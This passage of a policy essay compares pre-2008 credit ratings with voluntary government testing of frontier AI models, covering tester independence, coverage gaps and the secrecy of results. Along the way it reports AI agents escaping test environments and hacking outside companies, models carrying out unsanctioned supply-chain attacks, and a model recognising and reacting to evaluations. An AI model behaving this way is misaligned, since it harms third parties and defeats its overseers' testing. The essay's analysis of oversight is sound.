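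The model's own output was more accurate than the final ratings, although expert judgment can improve on a crude model. Griffin and Tang could not explain the analysts' adjustments by the factors that might have justified them. This is strong evidence that the adjustments made the ratings worse, though it does not by itself show why the analysts made them.

The most obvious explanation for the inaccurate ratings is that issuers paid for them. Structured products brought in 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006, more than corporate bonds did. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* that accurate ratings would have discouraged investors and so reduced the agencies' profits. It also found that analysts at Moody's and S&P knew the mortgage market was becoming riskier. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies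 Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint, apparently written by Moody's chief executive in 2007, that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". Issuers wanted high ratings, and investors did not want downgrades of securities they already owned.

Issuers also paid for ratings of ordinary company bonds, which did not fail on anything like this scale, so payment cannot be the whole explanation. A small number of banks regularly brought the agencies large structured deals, so losing one of those banks may have cost an agency more than losing a company that issued bonds. The best evidence that competition for business affected the ratings comes from *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, which found that agencies adjusted their ratings upwards when a rival's assumptions were more lenient. That would also explain how two agencies with different assumptions approved the same tranches.

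### Shopping for an assessor

Ratings can also become too favourable even if every agency is honest, because an issuer can ask several agencies for an opinion and publish only the one it likes. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) analyses this mathematically. Suppose two agencies make unbiased estimates with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The higher of the two estimates is too favourable by 0.56 on average, and the highest of three by 0.85. The same effect makes the most optimistic of several developers a poor judge of whether to release a model. Shopping for ratings does more harm when an investment is complex, because the agencies disagree more and the issuer has a wider range of opinions to choose from.

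Investors could correct for this if they knew how many opinions the issuer had sought, but they may not know or think to ask. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models agencies that can also knowingly inflate ratings. In the model, two competing agencies can produce a worse outcome than one because issuers have more chances to shop for ratings. The model also finds that agencies are most tempted to inflate ratings when many investors take them at face value.

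The evidence on how much shopping happened is mixed. If an issuer hides the less favourable opinion, a tranche with only one rating should tend to do worse than one with two. An earlier draft by Benmelech and Dlugosz found roughly this pattern, with tranches rated by one agency alone, especially S&P, more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. Both results may be correct, because the first concerns downgrades early in the crisis and the second concerns defaults. The default evidence is closer to what investors cared about, and it is hard to reconcile with shopping as the main cause.

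### Investors who stopped looking

These errors would have mattered less if investors had checked the securities themselves. The chief executive of Citigroup told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a huge holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". The co-head of its investment bank had spent almost none of his time on these securities.

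Investors also misread what a rating covered. The agencies used the same letter grades for CDOs as for company bonds, so the two looked comparable. But a rating does not measure whether a default is likely to come in a recession, when investors can least afford the loss. Senior CDO tranches were especially likely to default then, and Coval and colleagues found that investors were getting far too little extra return to compensate. This is worse than the overweighting in Morris and Shin's model, where people at least know how accurate the public signal is.

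Some investors paid more for AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P, treating the two ratings as separate evidence even though each agency was adjusting its ratings in response to the other.

### Did a third agency help?

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch's market share rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings corresponded less closely to the yields that bond buyers demanded and predicted defaults less well. Before the crisis, many people had expected more competition to improve ratings, since Moody's and S&P had long dominated the business. In a 2009 draft, Becker and Milbourn suggested that competition weakens the incentive to protect a reputation. An agency protects its good name partly because that name will earn it money later, and it has less to protect if competitors will take some of that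 money.

But Fitch did not gain customers at random, and it may have grown most in industries where ratings would have changed anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined company bonds in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found no relationship between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, gained share, even though DBRS seemed relatively lenient.

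Competition among rating agencies may or may not have lowered the quality of ratings, but there is little evidence here that adding an assessor reliably raises it. This finding applies most directly to assessors paid by the organisations they assess. It is therefore a reason for caution about private AI evaluators that developers can hire and drop, but is much less relevant to adding another government institute.

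### How far the comparison with AI testing goes

The two-bond example applies almost directly to AI testers who use similar methods. Suppose the American and British institutes each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability in a model. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss it 5.5% of the time, and a developer that assumed 1% would be taking more than five times the risk it expected. The institutes' early tests used the same basic agent design, and a low limit on computing power can make a strong model look weak to either of them. Two reassuring reports may therefore provide little more evidence than one, as investors who paid extra for two ratings discovered.

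The institutes also depend on the companies they assess, though for access instead of money. An institute that annoys a developer could lose its chance to test the next model, much as a rating agency that annoyed an issuer could lose a fee. There is no evidence that Anthropic was punishing UK AISI when it withheld Mythos 5.1, or that either institute has softened a finding to keep a developer happy. In 2024 they published a report unfavourable to Anthropic, on how easily jailbreaks beat Claude's safeguards.

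Developers could in principle shop for assessors too. A company could give a model to several private evaluators and publish only the most favourable result, or give early access only to testers it expected to be lenient. Government institutes make selective publication harder when they publish their own findings, but developers can still choose lenient testers as long as access is voluntary.

The comparison is weaker on money, because developers pay the institutes no fee and a tester's income doesn't rise when a model gets a good result. Anthropic's promise in June to supply staff and computing power for government evaluations brings the institutes slightly closer to the agencies' position, particularly the poorly funded American centre. But the institutes have no large body of paying customers to lose. They also test far fewer products. CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations by May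 2026, while Moody's before 2008 was giving AAA ratings to that many mortgage securities in less than two working days.

The institutes publish a model's scores on particular tasks instead of giving it a letter grade, and in 2024 they expressly declined to treat those scores as a judgment of the model's safety. That should discourage the kind of reliance that did so much damage in finance, but may not prevent it. The rating agencies also stressed that their grades only ranked debts by risk, and investors still treated AAA as a promise of near-certain repayment.

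The most important difference is probably that banks' capital requirements depended on ratings, while no law lets a developer release a model because it scored well on a government test. Banks therefore designed tranches to be just safe enough for the grade they wanted, but a developer gains less by aiming for a particular score. The nearest thing to such a rule is the classified hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409, but crossing its threshold does not block a release, so developers have less incentive to stay just below it. If a future law required extra safeguards or a delay for every model above the threshold, developers would have much the same reason to stay just below it as banks had to design tranches that just qualified for AAA, although keeping the test secret would make this harder.

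## Which models do voluntary tests miss?

Unlike a bank that needed a credit rating, an AI developer can release a model without a government test, so the companies with the most to hide could opt out. But a well-known argument in economics implies that most of them would take part anyway.

### Why almost every developer might volunteer

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods may end up doing so even if no law requires it. Economists call this unravelling.

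Suppose five developers, A to E, have safety scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each knows its own score. Outsiders know that there is one developer at each level but not which is which, and a free government test would tell them. At first nobody has taken the test, so outsiders rate every developer at the average, 3. A and B take it because their scores are higher than that. The other three now average 2, so C takes it. D and E then average 1.5, so D takes it. Only E remains untested, and outsiders correctly conclude that it is the least safe. If outsiders assumed the worst of any developer that skipped the test, A, B, C and D would all take it at once.

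This stops working if the test costs too much. Suppose it costs a developer the equivalent of 1.2 points. A still joins, because 3.8 is better than 3. The rest then average 2.5, so B also joins, because it would have 2.8 after paying for the test. C, D and E now average 2, but C would have only 1.8 if it joined, so all three stay out. A real developer's costs include staff time and perhaps a later launch. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add the danger of leaks, noting that an evaluator who works with several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, which is a particular worry when developers share a tester.

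Outsiders must also be able to tell whether an untested developer refused the test or was never offered it. Suppose the test is free again, but the government never offers it to B. A and C take it. The three untested developers average about 2.3, so D, with a score of 2, is better off staying untested. In AI, outsiders often can't tell whether a developer refused an institute's request for a model or never received one.

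Finally, outsiders need to see the results. If they learn only that a developer took part, E gets as much credit as A. The American agreements of 2024 did not provide for outsiders to see the results. When the White House finished designing its voluntary hacking tests in August 2026, it did not say whether it would publish any results, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026).

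### Schemes that attracted the wrong members

A scheme that gives every member the same credit may appeal most to those who could not earn it otherwise. A well-studied example is Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry's trade association set up after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members promised to follow codes of good practice, but at first the programme had no explicit penalties for breaking them.

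King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies. They used about a decade of official toxic emissions records, starting in 1987, and adjusted for each company's size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members did, so the programme had not visibly improved them.

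Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, found a similar problem with seals that websites display to reassure visitors. Sites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely as other sites to be untrustworthy, based on safety ratings from a company that checked for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. TRUSTe did little to verify that applicants deserved its seal. A rival seal with stricter checks did not have this problem, which suggests that the checking matters more than whether a scheme is voluntary.

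An unsafe developer can't pass a government test just by making promises. But it can sign a testing agreement and then hand over its models late, briefly or with little information. If outsiders hear only about the agreement, it could become like the TRUSTe privacy seal, which untrustworthy websites were also able to get.

### Which developers and releases the institutes have tested

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in the American scheme in May 2026. By June, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to take part, though Tom's Hardware had written in May that every major American frontier laboratory now did. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report in June that officials had been emailing Meta to ask for its most capable models.

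The title of Hale (2026), *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, suggests that Meta was close to a deal. Meta was still among the developers invited to discuss the White House's hacking tests in August, but it is unclear whether the company has signed an agreement since. In September, Meta signed the White House accord, a separate scheme. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that signatories are to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. Meta could meet that commitment without giving any of its models to a government institute.

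UK AISI has tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in October 2026 it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Microsoft announced an agreement with the institute in May, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Meta and xAI were among the companies that promised at Bletchley Park in 2023 to work with governments on testing, but the promise did not commit them to hand over any particular model.

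Even a developer with an agreement may release a model that no institute has tested. Some evidence comes from a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It asked companies whether they had commissioned independent tests for dangerous abilities before releasing a particular model. OpenAI named government institutes and several private evaluators that had tested its o3 model. xAI said it had commissioned none.

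The table lists some major releases for which there is public evidence.

| Release | Government testing before release |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | US tests of hacking and biology; UK tests of hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, and early safeguards |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (2025) | UK tests of safeguards against biological misuse |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | UK tests lasting less than a week |
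| xAI's model in the 2025 survey | None commissioned, according to xAI |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | US and UK tests of safeguards |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (July 2026) | None mentioned in Meta's summary of its evaluations |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | No UK test |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | UK tests |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (late 2026) | UK tests of hacking |

The full record of testing is longer than the table. CAISI had completed 40 or more evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models, but NIST did not name the models in its announcement. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate what share of releases the government has tested. The table also probably overstates how well OpenAI and Anthropic are covered relative to other companies, because both have published a lot about their work with the institutes.

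### What Meta did instead

Meta tests its own models extensively. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and loss of control. Without safeguards, the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers, and Meta could not rule out that it had also reached the threshold for hacking. Meta judged that its safeguards reduced both risks to "moderate or lower", and released the model on that basis.

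A government tester could usefully check a judgment like that, because the release depended on the safeguards working as well as Meta thought. Meta did use some outside testers, including the private evaluator Apollo Research for the previous model in the series. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Apollo found that the model recognised tests more often than any other it had examined. Meta then found evidence that this had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or the decision to launch.

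Failing to test a Meta model for hacking may matter less than failing to test one from OpenAI. In Meta's own comparison, Muse Spark 1.1 solved 0.8% of the tasks in one difficult hacking test at the first attempt, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 14.8%. In another test, they scored 0.5% and 26%. But Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the Cybench hacking challenges at the first attempt, whereas OpenAI's o1 solved only 45% of them in 2024 with ten attempts at each.

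### Late, short and shallow tests

If a developer refuses a test, outsiders can at least look for the missing test. A poor test is harder to notice, because the developer can truthfully say that the government tested its model.

A test may come too late, as when CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent only after its release. A test may also be too short. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that at least one outside evaluator had continuous access for more than two weeks.

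Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators given three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. But a long test can delay a launch, and the developer may change the model so much during it that the released version no longer resembles the tested one.

How deeply evaluators can test a model depends on their access to it. With black-box access, they send the model requests and read its answers and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and may let them retrain it on their own data. With white-box access, they can examine and alter its internal calculations freely. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed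 commercial models. Charnock and colleagues also distinguish access to the model from information about it, such as its training data and how the company tested it.

They combine these into three access levels. The lowest, which they consider the minimum under the European code, consists of black-box access, basic information and at least 20 business days. A test lasting less than a week falls short of even that. Yet the government institutes have sometimes had deeper access than the lowest level requires. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, told the institutes how their safeguards worked and which weaknesses the companies already knew about.

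A pass can be much weaker evidence of safety if the test was hurried. Suppose 20% of new models have a certain dangerous ability. A thorough test finds it 80% of the time, a hurried one finds it 30% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. If the thorough test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 5%. If the hurried test finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 15%. An outsider who knows only that the model passed a government test can't tell which figure applies.

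### Open-weight and Chinese models

The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 covers only closed-source models, according to Axios' sources. If they were right, it leaves out open-weight models, for which testing before release is most valuable. A company can add safeguards to a closed model after launch, or switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

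A shallow test would also be less informative for an open-weight model, because users can retrain it to remove its safeguards or improve a dangerous skill. Evaluators need to be able to retrain it too, so they can estimate what users could turn it into. They can do this without the developer's permission once the model is public, but a bad result would then be too late to prevent the release.

The exemption could also encourage a company to release its model's weights openly to avoid a 30-day review. But an open release would give the model to competitors, which is a strong commercial reason not to do it. There is no evidence that any company has released weights openly to avoid a test.

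Several strong models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, come from Chinese developers, which have much less reason than American companies to join an American or British scheme. Some may be using other testers. In the 2025 survey, Zhipu AI said yes when asked about independent testing, but explained only that it "intended" to share its model with certain organisations, which it preferred not to name. It also reported more than three weeks of access, longer than OpenAI reported. Outsiders cannot check a test by unnamed organisations, so this answer should count for little.

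### Models used only inside a company

An AI model can cause harm before its developer releases it, or even if the developer never does. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents that month, which affected three companies. A government test scheduled shortly before a public launch could easily come after incidents like these.

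American government testers have evaluated some unreleased models. But the public agreements and the June order focus on giving the government access before a model is released to the public or to trusted partners. A company that uses a model only for its own research has no launch date to prompt a test, and outsiders may not know the model exists. This gap could grow if companies keep their most capable models to themselves for longer.

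### Is this adverse selection?

Membership in the American scheme is nearly the reverse of what King and Lenox found in the chemical industry. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had some of the most capable models, joined first. That is good for coverage, because a highly capable model can do more damage and its developer has more to lose from a bad result.

Companies that make voluntary commitments early may also be more likely to keep them. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these down into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence on each up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and earlier signatories tended to score higher. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, the last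 to sign, scored lowest, with 13%.

That pattern may partly reflect the kinds of company involved. Some of the later signatories mostly did not develop their own models, so commitments such as protecting model weights fitted them poorly. Wang and colleagues also measured what companies had disclosed, so a company that kept a commitment without disclosing it could score badly. Even the early signatories scored poorly on some commitments. Meta, for example, was one of 11 companies that scored zero on protecting model weights.

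The study also suggests that staying out of voluntary government testing is not a reliable sign of carelessness. Meta stayed out, but it signed the White House commitments in the first round and was among the six highest scorers, all of which scored at least 60%. The evidence against xAI is a little stronger, since it did not sign the commitments and said in 2025 that it had commissioned no outside test, but a company may be careful without outside testing.

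For the American developers that came later, political pressure is a better explanation than customers' suspicion of untested companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI announced their agreements one day after reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review, and by June officials were pressing Meta directly. Few results were public, so customers had little basis for comparing tested companies with untested ones. The order in which American developers joined still looks like unravelling, with the most confident companies going first and Meta left until last.

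The evidence does not show that voluntary government testing mainly attracts unsafe developers. Gaps in coverage are a greater concern, because a single untested developer can undo much of the benefit. In the earlier model of five developers considering a harmful release, at least one goes ahead 58% of the time without a shared government finding. This falls to 48% if two developers see the finding, 34% if four do, and 24% if all five do. Leaving out one developer therefore removes more than a quarter of the benefit. If that developer's own evidence is also biased towards release by one standard deviation, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to 61%, even though the other four have seen the finding.

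## What is lost when results for each model stay confidential?

A developer that takes part in government testing may never see the findings on its rivals' models. In the earlier model of five developers, separate confidential tests cut the chance of a harmful release from 58% to 34%, and a finding that all five see cuts it to 24%. Confidential tests therefore provide most of the benefit in that model. But the model leaves out that publishing a result also lets outsiders check it for mistakes and see whether a developer or a government ignored it.

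### Who learned of two findings

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other programs rely on, so it can reach everyone who installs those programs. Astra carried out such attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). UK AISI had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off, so ordinary customers would probably see this behaviour less often.

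OpenAI presumably knew about the problem by the time of the release or soon after. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* discussed it before UK AISI published its report, and mentioned independent tests in which the model exceeded its permitted scope. It is unclear when other government agencies learned of the problem. Rival developers and the public could read UK AISI's own account 25 days after the rollout began.

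OpenAI had written in its safety overview for Astra that, in its own evaluations, the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, because a model can improve on average and get worse in one kind of situation. But someone who had read only OpenAI's overview would have had little reason to expect the more than fourfold increase described in that account. On 9 September OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

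The finding was also useful to at least one rival, Anthropic. In October UK AISI published a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during the institute's testing that summer, so two companies' models had shown the same kind of fault. Anthropic could not assume that Astra's rate of 29.2% applied to its own models, but it could learn from the finding what to test for.

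An American finding from the same year was shared much less widely. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model a few days before the government forced it offline in June, and the centre's head was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Anthropic learned at least part of the result, since it later reported that CAISI's researchers considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". CAISI published nothing about the test, so rivals and the public know its conclusion only from Anthropic. They cannot find out how many attacks the researchers tried or whether any worked, and they cannot check Lutnick's decision to restrict the model against CAISI's evidence.

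### Degrees of disclosure

Between a full report and complete secrecy there are several intermediate forms.

| Form of disclosure | Example | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full technical report | Joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (2024) | Tasks, scores, margins of error and known faults in the tests |
| Named results on selected tests | UK AISI on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (2026) | How a particular model did on the tests the institute chose to report |
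| Summary by the developer | System cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | Whatever the developer includes |
| Results for an unnamed group | American models in the joint report on Kimi K3 (2026) | How good the best models are, but not which is which |
| Pooled trends | UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) | How fast abilities are improving |
| Classified result | The American hacking benchmark (2026) | Nothing, unless officials share it |

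Outsiders can properly check the testers' work only if full reports are published. The o1 report, for example, gives two conflicting scores for apprentice-level hacking, and readers can work out that one is probably a mistake because the report also gives the number of tasks. If the institutes had given the wrong figure to OpenAI in private, only OpenAI could have noticed.

A developer's summary is the hardest form to interpret, because readers don't know what it leaves out. Transformer noted that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. CAISI may have found none, or it may have found some that the companies did not mention, or could not mention because the government wanted them kept secret. These explanations imply very different things about how good the American tests are, and readers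 can't tell from the cards which one is right.

Pooled trends can be accurate and still useless for a particular release. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of evaluations, could help a developer judge how quickly its safeguards needed to improve, but not whether a competitor's new model was dangerous.

### The halt in American publication

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the president's executive order of 2 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the story, adds that CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its work with other agencies.

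The officials were reportedly worried that criminals might use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a reason to withhold some details, but it does not explain halting all reports. Rivalry within the government may also have contributed, since some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The accounts come from unnamed sources, so the motive remains uncertain.

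The halt was only partial. CAISI finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and later published it (CAISI, 2026). On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI jointly published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3. In October the American centre, by then called CAISSI, helped to publish guidance on incidents involving AI agents. That month, Scale AI released a test of chemistry risks that it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The Associated Press therefore overstated the case when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

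For American models, however, there is no sign that publication has resumed. NIST's list of AI news in mid-November included no new assessment of a named American model, and on 24 November CAISI's page still featured the assessment of GLM-5.2. But the halt may have changed less than the headlines implied, because the public had stopped getting regular assessments of American models well before the administration told CAISI to stop publishing. In early June, before anyone reported the order, the model assessments on NIST's list since the joint reports of 2024 were already of Chinese models.

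In the Kimi K3 report, the centre names the Chinese models but not the best American ones. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and GLM-5.2 completed 11, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, the best models took full control of the target in an average of 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

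The report also came out only a week after Kimi K3's release, shortly before the planned release of its weights. It was preliminary and covered only a few tests, but its speed suggests that technical work is not the main reason results for American models take longer or never appear. CAISI didn't have to protect a relationship with Moonshot AI, the model's developer, or worry about embarrassing an American company.

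Members of Congress have had little success finding out more. The Associated Press reported that they began asking in August why CAISI's reports had stopped. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that in nearly two years the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests or produced any documents. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) does not mention CAISI, so her complaint is evidence about the department's general practice rather than this decision.

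### Secret rules

The administration has kept both the rules for its tests and the results secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune on 4 August, reported that the White House had no plans to publish its voluntary testing framework. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies had reviewed a draft that day, but other competitors, independent researchers and the companies' customers had not. CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished in September.

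The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages that month. Marcus (2026) titled his article *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, but qualified this as "very partly". The two sides in the lawsuit agreed on further disclosure, but the White House cyber office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

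Keeping the rules for testing secret is harder to justify than keeping the results secret. An attacker might learn something from a list of the tasks a model can complete, but would gain little from knowing which agency reviews the model or how long a review takes. Forlini wrote that the White House's reason for keeping the rules secret was unclear, and might be national security, a wish to avoid input from outside researchers and experts, or something else.

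Five Democratic senators had raised a commercial objection the day before her article appeared. In their letter, described in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they argued that customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off American ones. They asked for an unclassified account of the policy, with a classified annex if necessary. The same arrangement would work for test results, since officials could publish the conclusion and keep the dangerous details in the annex.

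### What secrecy protects

One good reason to keep some results confidential is that a detailed finding can itself be dangerous. UK AISI withheld its biology results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A working jailbreak is also dangerous, at least until the developer has blocked it. Security researchers normally tell a product's maker about a flaw first and the public after it is fixed. OpenAI could safely describe the flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent because it had already fixed them. The danger is a reason to delay publication and leave out instructions, but it rarely requires hiding a score permanently.

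Trade secrets matter most before a launch, when a published result would reveal that a model exists and roughly how good it is. The testers may also know how its safeguards work. After the launch, a score on a public test reveals much less, since competitors can run the test themselves. But they cannot normally test the version without safeguards, so a company still has some reason to keep those results private.

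Test questions need protection too, because a model may train on any that become public. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme that NIST began in August to score AI models on data their developers have not seen, starting with image analysis. A tester can still publish scores while keeping the questions private, as UK AISI did with its hacking tasks in 2024, but outsiders then cannot check the questions for faults.

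The most serious argument for confidentiality is that developers might stop sharing models with a tester that embarrassed them. As long as access is voluntary, an institute that publishes everything could lose access to the models it wants to test. The evidence from 2026 is mildly reassuring. UK AISI published its unfavourable report on GPT-6 Astra in September, and OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Anthropic did withhold Mythos 5.1 from the institute, but it withheld that model from every organisation outside the United States, so the institute's openness was probably not the reason. But OpenAI is only one company and already publishes a lot, so a more secretive developer might react differently.

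### Delayed and pooled results

If publication has to wait, the length of the delay matters a great deal. Anthropic could read UK AISI's results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 before it launched Fable 5 in June. If the institute had waited 90 days after each launch, those results would have come out in July or later, too late for that decision. A fixed delay of a few weeks would give a developer time for most repairs and stop it from postponing an awkward result indefinitely. Private evaluators can publish sooner. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports how the model performed on real, named software, was online within days of the launch.

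Publishing an average for several models protects their developers less than it seems to. Suppose *n* companies each have one model in a group whose average score is *m*. A company that knows its own score, *x*, can work out that the others average

(*nm* − *x*)/(*n* − 1).

When an average covers only two companies, each can work out the other's exact score. If the 28.5 steps in the Kimi K3 report were the average of two models, a developer whose own model had completed 27 would know that the other had completed 30. The report also states that the most capable models completed the whole attack in six and seven of ten attempts. UK AISI had already published a result of six out of ten for the newer Mythos Preview, so an outsider could guess the name of one of the models. Pooling may therefore hide more from the public than from competitors. That is a poor way to protect trade secrets, but it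 is better than nothing for preventing a harmful release, because competitors are the ones who need the information.

### What aviation does with near misses

Developers could also report their own failures in confidence to a neutral body, which would then warn everyone else. American aviation has done this for half a century. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but about six weeks later a TWA crew who had not heard about it made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

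The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could take away their licences. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call for more details. They then remove the names, alert whoever can fix the problem, and add the account to a public database.

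The FAA also may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. It generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The system has collected well over a million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, they can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is.

Parts of such a system already exist for AI. The Frontier Model Forum lets its members exchange information about flaws in confidence, but it does not publish an anonymous record. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a government workshop in May 2026, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal notification of a government authority. The aviation system combines features of both, because a government body receives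 the reports but uses them for learning instead of enforcement.

In September ten members of the House of Representatives from both parties wrote that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. A voluntary system would not fully address their concern, since developers would still choose what to report. But companies would probably report more near misses than they disclose publicly, because they could do so without damaging their reputations. The aviation system excludes accidents, and serious AI incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face would likewise need a separate, compulsory channel.

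Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so readers might be able to identify the company from a description of an unusual failure. The neutral body could leave out identifying details, but those might be the ones other developers need.

The protection from punishment might be the most valuable part to copy. In June, a report from Amazon about one way around Fable 5's safeguards led the government to restrict two of Anthropic's models within days. This gives developers a reason to keep quiet about similar flaws in their own models. UK AISI has no power to punish companies, so it could take NASA's role more easily than CAISI, whose staff have reportedly begun answering informally to the White House.

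## Does a government test reduce other scrutiny?

A government test adds to the scrutiny of an AI model only if everyone else keeps checking as carefully as before. The public and customers might take "tested by the government" to mean "approved by the government", developers might do less testing of their own, and courts or legislators might excuse tested developers from lawsuits or other rules. In AI, the last possibility has the best evidence, because lawmakers have drafted bills that offer such exemptions in exchange for testing. Evidence on the first two comes mostly from drugs and aircraft.

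### How developers describe government tests

The institutes said in 2024 that their results did not show whether a model was fit for release. No developer claims government approval in the statements below, but each statement omits information a reader would need to judge the test.

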